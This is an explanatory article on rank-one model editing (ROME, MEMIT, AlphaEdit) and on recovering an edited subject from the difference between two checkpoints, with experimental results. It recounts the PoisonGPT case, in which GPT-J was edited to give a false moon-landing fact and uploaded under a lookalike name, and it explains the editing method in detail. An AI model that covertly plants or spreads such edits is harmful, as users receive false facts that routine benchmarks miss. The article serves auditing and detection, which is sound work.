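# Recovering the edited subject and the new fact from a rank-one weight difference

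## How a rank-one edit writes a new fact into a model

Model editing means changing a particular fact in a trained language model by altering its weights directly, without further training. The best-known methods add a rank-one matrix, which is the product of a column vector and a row vector, to one of the model's weight matrices.

A rank-one edit leaves a trace in the weights. Suppose someone publishes a model and describes it as an unmodified copy of a known base model. An auditor who has the base checkpoint (the original model's stored weights) can subtract it from the copy, matrix by matrix. If the copy is unmodified, every difference is zero. If only one matrix differs, and the difference has rank one, the auditor has good reason to suspect an edit and would want to know which fact it changed.

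In a 2023 demonstration described in *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real one. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not mention the edit. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin went public. The original and edited models differed by 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language. This is not very surprising, since ToxiGen has nothing to do with the moon, but it means that a routine check of this sort would have missed the edit.

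They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

### Facts, keys and values

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object. In practice, the relation is a prompt template with a gap for the subject. The PoisonGPT edit used the template "The {} was", the subject "first man who landed on the moon" and the new object "Yuri Gagarin". Editing is not malicious in itself. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the example of updating a model by replacing Olaf Scholz with Friedrich Merz as the answer to the prompt "The chancellor of Germany is".

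The edited models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the outputs of attention and a feed-forward network to each vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately. A first matrix turns the vector into a longer one, a nonlinear function pushes the negative entries to zero or close to it, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original length.

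ROME edits the second matrix. Call it W, call its input k and its output v, so that v = Wk. A matrix like this can serve as a lookup table. If a set of input vectors k₁, k₂, … point in sufficiently different directions, there is a W that sends each of them approximately to an output of one's choosing, all at once. The inputs are then the keys and the outputs the values. The idea of such a "linear associative memory" goes back to 1972, and in 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed reading feed-forward layers as key-value stores, neuron by neuron. Meng and colleagues treat the whole second matrix as one store. (Attention has "keys" and "values" too, which are unrelated.)

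### ROME step by step

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit using an experiment they call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) on 1,000 factual prompts that it completes correctly. They then added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the average probability of the correct object from 27.0% to 8.5%. In a further run, they kept the noise but restored the clean value of one internal vector to see how much of the lost probability returned. Restoring a middle-layer vector at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect, recovering 8.7 percentage points on average at layer 15. At that token, the feed-forward modules mattered much more than attention (a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6). Trial edits at many combinations of layer and token also worked best in this region, and generalised best around layer 18, the layer they edited.

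In some traces, the decisive token comes before the subject's last token. It is "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". ROME still reads the subject at its last token. This consistency helps an auditor, who knows which token position to examine and has already found the changed layer by subtracting the weights.

Next comes the key vector, k∗. The editor runs the model on short texts that end with the subject and records the input to W at the subject's last token. Since that input varies somewhat with whatever precedes the subject, the editor averages over several random prefixes:

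k∗ = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject, xⱼ is a short text that the model itself generated, and k(·) is the recorded input. The main text of the ROME paper gives 50 prefixes of two to ten tokens, while its implementation appendix gives twenty, ten with five tokens and ten with ten. The discrepancy seems harmless, because using longer or more numerous prefixes changed the overall editing score by at most 0.1, while using none lowered it from 89.2 to 86.1. These scores measure the quality of edits rather than the vectors, but they suggest that an auditor who draws new prefixes will get about the same average as the editor, whose own random prefixes are no longer available.

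The editor uses gradient descent to find a value vector, v∗, that would make the model complete the prompt with the new object if the layer output v∗ at the subject's last token. Each step adjusts the vector to raise the log-probability of the new object, averaged over the same prefixes. A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model continues "{subject} is a", so that, for example, the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after the edit places it in Paris. The search runs for at most 20 steps and changes no weights. The relation enters the procedure only during this search, through the wording of the prompt.

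What remains is to change W so that it sends k∗ to v∗. Write r∗ = v∗ − Wk∗ for the value change, the gap between the output that the editor wants and the output that the base matrix gives. The weight difference is then

ΔW = r∗ k∗ᵀC⁻¹ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

| Symbol | What it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| k∗ | key vector, a column | selects the subject |
| r∗ | value change, a column | gives the direction in which the output moves |
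| C | key covariance, a square matrix | keeps the edit away from directions that ordinary text uses a lot |
| k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ | a single number | sets the size, so that the key k∗ produces exactly r∗ |

Multiplying ΔW by any key k gives r∗ times the number (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗). The edited layer therefore always adds a multiple of r∗ to its old output. The row vector determines the multiple, which is 1 for k∗ itself.

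### Why the covariance is there

W also processes every other token the model reads, and the edit should change its outputs for those tokens as little as possible. This is why the update uses C, which the simplest rank-one matrix sending k∗ to r∗ would not need. Let the columns of K be keys from ordinary text and the columns of V their values. The edit replaces W with the matrix Ŵ that minimizes the squared error between ŴK and V while satisfying Ŵk∗ = v∗ exactly.

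If the old W was already the best fit, it satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The extra condition adds one term, so ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ, where Λ is an unknown column vector. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives ΔW = Λk∗ᵀC⁻¹. Requiring that ΔWk∗ equal r∗ fixes Λ as r∗ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗), which gives the formula above. Treating the old W as the best fit is an idealisation, since nobody trained the model to solve this least-squares problem.

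For example, suppose keys have two entries and ordinary text uses the first much more than the second, so that C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Let k∗ = (1, 1). Without C, the row vector of the edit would be (0.5, 0.5), and a unit key along either axis would receive half of r∗. With C, the row vector is (0.2, 0.8). The key k∗ still receives exactly r∗, but a unit key along the first axis receives a fifth of it. Summed over ordinary text, the squared disturbance falls from 1.25 to 0.8 (in units of the squared length of r∗).

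The same example shows why an auditor cannot read the subject's key, k∗, directly from the weight difference. The rows of ΔW point along (0.2, 0.8), but k∗ points along (1, 1). To recover the direction of k∗ from those rows, the auditor has to undo the multiplication by C⁻¹, which requires knowing C.

Anyone with the base checkpoint can estimate C. Meng and colleagues did so from 100,000 keys, taken at every kind of token in a sample of Wikipedia articles. The overall scale of C does not matter, because it cancels between the numerator and denominator of the formula.

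*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes ROME as having no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts in the same matrix. That seems too strong, because C is meant to protect ordinary text on average, although it doesn't guarantee that any single fact is preserved.

### A slip in the original code

The code that Meng and colleagues released does not quite compute this formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, were trying to find out why certain single edits made a model collapse into repeating one word. They found that the code uses the prefix-averaged key in some places and the key of the plain prompt, without any prefix, in others. With k° for the plain key, the program computes

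ΔW = (v∗ − Wk°) k∗ᵀC⁻¹ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k°)

If the two keys differ a lot, the denominator can be very small, which makes the update very large. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) also reports that the plain key lies far from the averaged key in the collapsing cases. The repaired version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout and produced far fewer abnormally large updates across 5,000 single edits to GPT-J.

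The slip is less of a problem for the auditor than it looks, because the faulty and repaired formulas share the row vector k∗ᵀC⁻¹ and differ only in the column vector. p-ROME, a variant from the same paper, uses the plain key everywhere and so leaves a different row vector in the weights. An auditor who doesn't know which program the editor ran is better off trying both kinds of key.

### What came after ROME

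ROME edits one fact at a time, and its inventors meant it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. Most later work has focused on editing many facts without damaging the model. MEMIT (2023) spreads the change over several layers and solves for a whole batch of keys and values at once; PMET and EMMET are from the same generation. AlphaEdit (2025) restricts the update to directions that the keys of preserved knowledge don't use. This restriction is only approximate in practice, because the editor estimates those directions from a finite sample. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) lists several successors, among them BetaEdit, EvoEdit and LOKI, that measure how much the update still affects preserved knowledge or extend the idea to long series of edits. *MetaKE* (2026) adds a variant of AlphaEdit that confines the edits to a few layers, and SPHERE, which is designed to keep the neurons' weight vectors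 evenly spread.

These editing methods are closely related. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a single objective with one weight for getting the new facts right and another for preserving the old ones. As the first weight grows without limit, the solution becomes of the ROME type; as the second grows, it approaches AlphaEdit. All of the methods still start from a key at the subject's last token and a value found by gradient descent. ROME is also still used as a test case. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes ROME among the four methods whose edits it tries to undo.

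### The edit depends on the subject's name

Since the row vector of ΔW responds to keys that resemble k∗, the new fact appears when the prompt contains the subject. A prompt that gives the object and asks for the subject contains no token with such a key, so the edited model should respond to it as the original model would. Meng and colleagues noted that their edits work in only one direction and that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

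Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, measured how one-sided these edits are. After a ROME edit, Llama-3-8B named Hoagy Carmichael as the songwriter of "Tainted Love" when the prompt began with Carmichael, but when the question began with the song, it still named Ed Cobb, the actual songwriter. Across the whole question set, the edited models gave the new object 98.69% of the time in the forward direction but recovered the subject in only 0.24% of the reversed questions. AlphaEdit's results were similar, at 98.45% and 0.88%. On the reversed questions, the probability of the original answer barely changed after the edit.

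When Xu and colleagues asked about the reversed fact in a yes-or-no question instead, ROME's figure rose to 34.86%. This may be partly because such a question ("Whether the capital of England is Paris?") has to mention the subject.

The edit's effect depends on the key vector, not on the exact string. The PoisonGPT demonstration used a question about the first person "to set foot on the moon", which is not the string used in the edit, and the model still gave the false answer. Different words can evidently produce a similar enough key. The edit also has some effect on other subjects. On prompts about related subjects that should have kept their old object, GPT-2 XL gave the correct object a higher probability than the false one 78.1% of the time before editing and 75.4% after ROME edits.

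Recent work suggests that the old fact also survives in the edited model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask that deletes 10% of the entries of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL. On ROME edits not used in training, the mask made the model prefer the original object again in 82% of cases. They conclude that the edit suppresses the old fact, without overwriting anything, by making later layers attend too much to the signal it adds. If so, this would help explain why related facts don't change.

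### The two standard datasets

Nearly all the evidence on recovering edits comes from artificial edits, most of them drawn from two datasets. zsRE is a set of factual questions and answers taken from question-answering research. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME, contains 21,919 false sentence-completion statements, chosen so that the model initially assigns the new object a low probability.

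CounterFact contains 20,391 different subjects but only 749 different objects, and Youssef and colleagues count 34 relations. This matters for interpreting later results, because a random guess from these lists is far more likely to get the relation right than the subject. According to the benchmark comparison in *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), neither dataset tests prompts that use another name for the subject or reverse the relation.

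### What the auditor has, and what is missing

The auditor has both checkpoints and usually the published code of the editing method. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) list their assumptions for the opposite case, in which an attacker wants to recover private information that a company tried to edit away. The attacker has the weights from before and after the edit, the editing algorithm with its settings, and the covariance C. The attacker also has a list of candidate subjects and prompt templates that includes the true ones. Youssef and colleagues assume less information, since they work from the edited model alone.

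The subject, the relation and the new object are missing, and the formula suggests that they will not be equally easy to recover. The subject went into the key vector, which anyone can recompute for each name on a list and compare with the key obtained by inverting the formula. The new object went into r∗ through a gradient search, so no equation leads from r∗ back to a word. The relation has no vector of its own and affected the edit only through the prompt that the editor used while searching for v∗.

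Outside the laboratory, the most doubtful assumption is probably that the candidate list contains the edited subject. The subjects in the datasets have entries in a public database, so they are easy to list. But the subject of the PoisonGPT edit was "first man who landed on the moon", a description rather than a name. A list of the world's people, places and companies would include Neil Armstrong but might well not include that phrase.

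## What the algebra says can be recovered

The auditor has to recover two vectors from ΔW: the key vector k∗, which identifies the edited subject, and the value change r∗, which is also needed to find out what changed about that subject. In the ROME formula, ΔW is the column r∗ times the row k∗ᵀC⁻¹, divided by a scalar. So the auditor splits ΔW into its column and row, then multiplies the row by C to cancel C⁻¹. Both steps are exact if the editor followed the formula, and updates that depart from it need separate tests.

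The formula is still in use. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives ROME's update and averaged key in the same form as the original paper, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) does the same for MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts.

### Splitting the weight difference

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces of the form σuvᵀ, where u is a column of length 1, v is another vector of length 1, and σ is a positive number. In a singular value decomposition, the u's of different pieces are perpendicular to each other, and so are the v's. The number of pieces is the rank. A rank-one matrix has a single piece:

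ΔW = σuvᵀ

Comparing this with the ROME formula shows that u points along r∗ and v along C⁻¹k∗. The singular value σ combines the lengths of r∗ and C⁻¹k∗ with the denominator of the formula, so σ alone does not determine any of them.

If ΔW had exactly rank one, the auditor could read r∗ off any nonzero column and k∗ᵀC⁻¹ off any nonzero row, up to scale, without a singular value decomposition. But checkpoints store rounded numbers, so the difference between two of them has rank one only approximately. The decomposition then gives one large singular value and many tiny ones, and the auditor keeps the large one. It also works for edits of several facts, where no single row is enough.

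The auditor now has the direction of the value change without knowing C or the subject. Recovering the key takes another step.

### Undoing the covariance

Multiplying ΔW by C on the right cancels the inverse:

ΔW·C = r∗k∗ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The rows of this matrix point along k∗ itself. The equation already appears in the appendix where Meng and colleagues derive ROME, as (Ŵ − W)KKᵀ = Λk∗ᵀ, one line before they multiply by C⁻¹ to get the update. Sun and colleagues use it in reverse, decomposing ΔW·C to recover the direction of k∗. They then compute a key for each name on the candidate list and score the name by the absolute cosine between its key and the recovered direction. A score of 1 means the two vectors lie on the same line, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

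A small example shows what goes wrong without C. Let keys have three entries and outputs have two, with C = diag(4, 1, 1), k∗ = (2, 1, 0) and r∗ = (3, −1). Then C⁻¹k∗ = (0.5, 1, 0) and k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ = 2, so ΔW has the rows (0.75, 1.5, 0) and (−0.25, −0.5, 0). Both rows are multiples of (1, 2, 0) rather than of k∗. Suppose the candidate list contains the edited subject and one other name, whose key is (0.4, 1, 0.1).

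| Candidate's key | Cosine with the rows of ΔW | Cosine with the rows of ΔW·C |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0), the edited subject | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| (0.4, 1, 0.1), another name | 0.99 | 0.74 |

An auditor who skipped multiplying by C would confidently pick the wrong name. C⁻¹ shrank the first entry of the key, because ordinary text uses that entry heavily, and the wrong candidate is small in that entry. Multiplying by C turns the rows into (3, 1.5, 0) and (−1, −0.5, 0), which reverses the order of the candidates.

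The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that the ranking can flip. How often it would flip in a real model depends on how unevenly the keys produced by ordinary text are spread across directions.

The auditor could also leave ΔW alone and multiply each candidate's key by C⁻¹. The true key again scores 1.00, but the wrong one now scores 0.93, so the margin is much narrower. This also requires inverting C, which magnifies errors in directions that ordinary text hardly uses. Multiplying ΔW by C avoids the inversion.

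### Scale and sign

The decomposition recovers the line along which each vector lies, but not the vector's length or sign. If we multiply both k∗ and r∗ by the same nonzero number c, the numerator and the denominator of the ROME formula both scale by c², so ΔW stays the same. In the example, the key (−4, −2, 0) with the value change (−6, 2) would have produced the same ΔW as the real pair. The sign that numerical software returns is therefore arbitrary.

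Length and sign hardly matter for finding the subject, because the absolute cosine ignores both. Sign matters more for the object, because flipping a vector's sign tends to make the words it promoted less likely. An auditor who tries to read r∗ as words therefore needs to know its sign.

A matched subject settles both questions. The auditor runs the base model on text containing the name, records the key, and computes

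r∗ = ΔWk∗ and v∗ = (W + ΔW)k∗

In the example, ΔW times (2, 1, 0) gives (3, −1), which has the right length and sign. If the base matrix gave (2, 1) for this key, the new value vector is (5, 0). The key can be recorded just as well from the edited model, since the edit changes only what happens after the key enters W.

The auditor's key will differ a little from the editor's, who used other random prefixes. Write k̂ for the auditor's version. Then

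ΔWk̂ = r∗ · (k̂ᵀC⁻¹k∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

so the result still lies exactly along r∗, and only its length is off. With k̂ = (1.8, 1.2, 0), for instance, it comes out as (3.15, −1.05), which is 5% too long. The sign is right as long as the fraction is positive. The estimate of v∗ is less robust, because it also includes Wk̂, and an error in the key can push that in any direction.

Because of an error that Gupta and colleagues found in ROME's original code, recovery uses two different keys. The averaged key is still the one to match against the rows of ΔW·C, but the plain key k° gives the exact value, since ΔWk° = v∗ − Wk° and therefore (W + ΔW)k° = v∗. Multiplying ΔW by the averaged key gives a vector parallel to v∗ − Wk° but of the wrong length.

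The difference should usually be modest, but not always. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* reports that the average absolute size of the denominator in GPT-2 XL was 0.04 for edits that wrecked the model, compared with 9.60 for normal edits. In GPT-J, the averages were 0.04 and 12.78. For the edits that wrecked the model, a value change computed from the averaged key could be a hundred or more times too long. It could also have the wrong sign if the denominator was negative, which cannot be determined from the absolute values.

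Nearly all of these cases in the two models involved a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token has nothing before it to attend to, and its internal vectors look quite different from those at later positions. Llama 3 and Mistral do not have this problem because their tokenizers put an extra marker at the start of the text. When auditing the older models, it is therefore better to compute a candidate's key with a few words in front of the name, which gives a more representative vector than the bare name.

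### Several facts at once

ROME requires the edited matrix to return the new value exactly. MEMIT relaxes this to a least-squares fit, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, which makes it possible to solve for a whole batch at once. Let the columns of K now be the keys of the N edited facts, and let the columns of R be their value changes. The update that Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, derived is

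ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Here C is λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. The weight λ, typically 15,000, sets how strongly the edit preserves old associations relative to new ones.

Multiplying by C no longer cancels the inverse, because the inverse now contains the edited keys too. Sun and colleagues get around this with the Woodbury identity, a standard result that expresses the inverse of a matrix plus a low-rank correction through the inverse of the original matrix. In this case it yields

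Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹ = (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. To check this, multiply both sides by I + KᵀC⁻¹K on the left and by C + KKᵀ on the right. Both become Kᵀ + KᵀC⁻¹KKᵀ. Substituting the identity into the update and multiplying by C gives

ΔW·C = R(I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹Kᵀ

Every row of this matrix is a weighted sum of the edited keys. If the N keys are linearly independent, and the N value changes are too, the matrix has rank N and its rows span the same space as the keys. The auditor can therefore get the number of edits from the rank and the space from the N leading right singular vectors, which form the columns of a matrix V_N. This space does not depend on λ, so the auditor does not need to know λ.

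The algebra does not determine the individual keys. If ΔW·C = AKᵀ, then (AB⁻¹)(BKᵀ) is the same matrix for any invertible N-by-N matrix B, so a different set of keys with a different A would explain the weights equally well. For example, the keys (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) span the same plane as (0, 1, 0) and (3, −2, 0). Singular vectors don't resolve this, because they are perpendicular by construction and the keys of real subjects need not be.

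So the auditor tests each candidate against the whole space, using the score

ρ = ‖V_Nᵀk‖ / ‖k‖

which is the length of the part of k inside the space, divided by the length of k. It equals 1 for a key that lies entirely in the space, and for a single edit it reduces to the absolute cosine. The N highest-scoring names are the auditor's guess.

An unedited name could also score 1 if its key were a linear combination of edited keys. This should be rare in a high-dimensional space. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries, and a random direction would typically score only about 0.08 against the space of 100 edits. Real keys are not random and probably resemble one another, so unedited names probably score higher than this. Only experiments can show how far apart the scores of edited and unedited names are.

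Once the auditor has matched the subjects, the facts come apart again, because ΔWkᵢ is the change that the edited layer makes for subject i. It isn't quite the value change that the editor asked for, since MEMIT only approximates it. With a single fact, the layer adds r∗ times q/(1 + q), where q = k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗. In the earlier example q is 2, so MEMIT would have added (2, −0.67) instead of (3, −1). An auditor who has every key and also knows λ can correct for this:

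R = ΔWK(I + (KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹)

Unlike the search for subjects, this step depends on the overall scale of C. But the uncorrected ΔWkᵢ may be more useful, since it describes what the edited layer does.

### What the rank counts, and which layer to use

The rank can be lower than the number of facts because it in effect counts distinct keys. In the published formula, a MEMIT key depends on the subject and the random prefixes but not on the relation. Two edits to the same person, say to a birthplace and an employer, would then share a key. Together they would add only one to the rank, and ΔW would contain the sum of their value changes. Sun and colleagues consider shared keys almost impossible unless both subject and prompt are the same. That would be reasonable if the editor computed keys from full prompts, in which the words before the name can differ, but it does not follow from the formula.

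The rank of ΔW also does not show whether the editor made the changes together. A series of ROME edits to one matrix adds one rank-one matrix per fact, and the rows of ΔW·C again span the space of the keys. The keys are the same as in the base model, because changing W does not affect its own input at the subject's token. An auditor who finds rank 10 can therefore look for about ten subjects, whether the editor used one batch or ten separate edits.

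MEMIT also edits several layers, six of them in GPT-J. It works upward from the lowest, dividing the remaining change equally among the layers still to be edited, so the lowest layer receives a sixth of the total. After editing each layer, it recomputes the keys for the next one. Sun and colleagues therefore look for subjects in the lowest edited layer, where the base model can reproduce the keys because no earlier change has affected them. For higher layers, an auditor could take the keys from the edited checkpoint instead, since its lower layers contain the changes that were in place when MEMIT computed those keys.

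AlphaEdit, which restricts the update by means of a projection matrix P, loses some information for good. By the same kind of algebra, Sun and colleagues obtain

ΔW = R(I + KᵀPK)⁻¹KᵀP

The rows span the space of the projected keys PK, with no C to undo. ΔW does not depend on the part of the keys that P removes, so that part cannot be recovered from ΔW. The auditor therefore has to apply P to the candidates' keys before comparing them. This works if the projected keys still differ enough to tell subjects apart.

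### The recovery theorem

Sun and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, ranking the candidates by ρ returns exactly the N edited subjects of a MEMIT update. The candidates' keys come from one generic prompt, such as "The mother tongue of {} is", because the auditor does not know the editor's prompts.

| Assumption | How the auditor could check it |
|---|---|
| C is invertible | Compute it from ordinary text |
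| The N keys are linearly independent, and so are the N value changes | Only partly: the rank of ΔW gives the number of independent directions, not the number of facts |
| The candidate list contains every edited subject | Impossible to guarantee in advance |
| Under the generic prompt, every edited subject's key makes a smaller angle with the space of edited keys than any other candidate's key does, by at least δθ | Make test edits with known subjects and measure the angles |

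The theorem also guarantees a gap. The angle of the best unedited candidate exceeds that of the worst edited one by at least δθ.

Most of the algebra is in the earlier proof that the singular vectors span the same space as the keys, which needs only the assumptions about C and linear independence. The final result then follows almost immediately, because the last assumption in the table already ranks every edited subject above every other candidate. Whether the method works therefore depends on whether that assumption holds for the way a particular model represents names.

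That claim is empirical and has two parts. Different subjects must have distinguishable keys, and each subject's key must stay much the same from prompt to prompt. If the auditor used the editor's own prompt, only the first part would matter. Sun and colleagues found support for the second part in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where each of ten well-known people had very similar vectors across ten prompt templates. Ten names is a small sample, and measured recall on larger lists is stronger evidence.

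The procedure can recover the subject only if the auditor's list contains it, which depends on the list rather than the model. If the subject is missing, the procedure still returns N names, because it takes the N highest scores. A low top score would suggest that the subject is missing, but the right threshold varies from model to model, so the auditor would have to calibrate it on test edits.

### When the covariance is only an estimate

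The auditor may not have the editor's exact C. Let C′ be the auditor's version and E = C′ − C the error. The rows of ΔW·C′ then span the space of the vectors C′C⁻¹k, which is a tilted copy of the space of the keys. Sun and colleagues bound the largest angle of tilt, θ:

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ · ‖C⁻¹V_N‖

Here ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A tilt of θ can move an edited subject's key at most θ further from the space and an unedited one at most θ closer, so the gap shrinks by at most 2θ. Recovery therefore remains exact if C′ is positive definite (symmetric, with only positive eigenvalues) and

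‖E‖ < sin(δθ/2) / ‖C⁻¹V_N‖

In the three-entry example, the true key makes an angle of 0° with the recovered line and the wrong one about 42°, so δθ is 42°. The norm ‖C⁻¹V_N‖ is 0.5, and the condition allows errors of up to about 0.72. Suppose the auditor estimates the first entry of C as 3.5 instead of 4. The bound then guarantees a gap of at least 13°, and the actual gap is about 36°. The wrong candidate ranks above the true one only when the estimate falls below about 1.8. The auditor picked the wrong name by ignoring C, which amounts to estimating that entry as 1.

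The bound is cautious, so an auditor whose estimate fails the condition may still find the right subjects. It needlessly counts a difference in scale as error. If C′ were exactly twice C, the error would count as very large, although the recovered space would be exactly right. The bound is also strict when edited keys lie partly in directions that ordinary text rarely uses, because C⁻¹ magnifies those directions.

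Under standard conditions, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. If the sample is very small, C′ may not be positive definite, and the theorem does not cover that case. The auditor can still do the calculation because it never inverts C′.

### What the weight difference does not contain

Even a perfectly recovered k∗ is only a list of numbers that the model's lower layers computed from text. The algebra does not reverse that computation to recover the subject's name, so the method needs a candidate list, a limitation that Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that future attacks might instead search for suitable text by gradient descent. That search might not find a unique answer, because two names for the same person, or two descriptions with the same last word, could have very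 similar keys.

The relation is not a separate item in ΔW either. In a ROME edit, the key and C determine the row direction of ΔW, so any information about the relation must be in r∗, mixed with the information about the object. Meng and colleagues describe v∗ as encoding the relation and the new object together, as one property of the subject. The search for v∗ never computes separate parts for "is located in" and "Paris".

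The search also affects r∗. It stops early if the loss falls below 0.05, and where it ends depends partly on the random prefixes, so two editors who wanted the same fact could get somewhat different vectors. The algebra also doesn't rule out two different prompts leading to nearly the same vector. Subtracting the old output Wk∗ adds another component, but the auditor can remove it after matching the subject.

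The wording of the editor's prompt is harder still to recover. These models process text from left to right, so words after the subject cannot affect the key and influence ΔW only through the search for v∗. Words before the subject can shift the key a little if the editor computed it from the full prompt, but averaging over prefixes makes this shift harder to detect.

The old object is also missing from ΔW, but an auditor who knew the subject and the prompt could recover it by querying the base model. Since ΔW reveals at most the subject, the auditor has to find the prompt another way, such as by running both models on a list of candidate templates.

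## Experiments that match the key vector to candidate subjects

The algebra identifies the direction of the edited subject's key or, after several edits, the space that the keys span. To test whether this is enough to pick the right name from a list, Sun and colleagues made edits with known subjects and then tried to find those subjects from the weights. They presented their method, KSTER, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. This section covers only the stage that finds the subject, because the second stage looks for the prompt and relies on the two models' answers.

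### The procedure

The auditor works on the lowest edited layer and goes through five steps.

1. Recover the space of the edited keys from ΔW·C, and take the number of edits, N, from the number of large singular values.
2. Put a candidate name into a generic sentence. Sun and colleagues mostly use "The mother tongue of {} is".
3. Run the base model on the sentence and record the key at the last token of the name.
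4. Compute the key's score ρ against the recovered space, which for a single edit is the absolute cosine.
5. Do the same for every name on the list, sort the names by score and keep the top N.

The sentence doesn't have to make sense for the name. The Space Needle has no mother tongue, but the model still produces a key for it. Apart from the name itself, only the words before it, "The mother tongue of", affect the key. Each name takes one pass through the model, which can stop at the edited layer. In GPT-J, MEMIT's edits usually begin at layer 3 of 28, so the auditor can skip most of the computation.

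### Why a generic sentence is enough

Sun and colleagues compared the keys of ten well-known people in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using sentences with long and varied openings before the name, such as "At the end of their life journey, the recorded place of death of". Each person's keys stayed very similar across sentences, even though the openings could have changed them a lot. This is probably because more than half of the model's attention in every sentence went to the name's own tokens.

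Research into why editors struggle to change several facts about one subject has also measured how similar key vectors are. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, worded the same fact as a statement, a question and an instruction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average cosine was 0.88 to 0.92 between keys of the same subject and 0.04 between keys of different subjects. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were above 0.84 and about 0.11. They used 200 samples from a dataset that Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built for *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*. Duan and colleagues found cosines close to 1 in GPT-J when two facts had the same subject. *EAMET* (2025), a paper on editing many facts at once, also describes the keys of different subjects as nearly perpendicular.

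In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) measured distances instead of cosines in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They wrote 100 statements about John Smith, each with a different relation, and compared them with 100 statements about different people.

| Wording | Average distance, all about John Smith | Average distance, all about different people |
|---|---|---|
| "{subject}'s {relation} is {object}" | 0.0 | 25.8 |
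| "The name of the {relation} of {subject} is {object}" | 10.5 | 26.2 |

When the person's name comes first, no earlier text can vary, so that person's keys are identical. When the relation comes first, the keys differ by about 40% of the distance between two different people's keys. If different people's keys are roughly perpendicular and equally long, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.84, in line with the figures for the larger models.

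Liu and colleagues found that in layers 7 to 11 of Qwen2.5-7B, a subject's keys vary slightly more with the wording in deeper layers, while keys of different subjects stay nearly perpendicular in all five layers. The smaller variation in lower layers is another reason to look for subjects in the lowest edited layer.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) got less reassuring results in *Keys to Robust Edits*. When they added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text to CounterFact prompts in Llama 2, the similarity between the new key and the original fell from 1 to between 0.2 and 0.9. The choice of similarity measure probably explains part of the disagreement. Yan and colleagues computed a normalised k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ because this quantity determines how strongly the edit responds to a prompt. Liu and colleagues found that C⁻¹ magnifies small differences between prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing the wording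 moved the edit's output by 26.1 on average with the usual C, but by 17.4 when they replaced C with the identity matrix. The gap was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B (2.6 against 2.2).

The auditor's score uses keys that are not multiplied by C⁻¹, so a change of wording should affect it less than it affects the edit. This is also a reason to multiply ΔW by C rather than multiply each candidate's key by C⁻¹. There is no reason to put 512 tokens of unrelated text before the name.

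The most direct test is to change the generic sentence and see whether the method still finds the subjects. Sun and colleagues tried five sentences on batches of 100 MEMIT edits and measured recall, the share of edited subjects that appeared among the top 100 names.

| Generic sentence | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The mother tongue of {} is" | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| "The US dollar {} earns each year is" | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
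| "The detailed address of {} is" | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| "We know that {} is" | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
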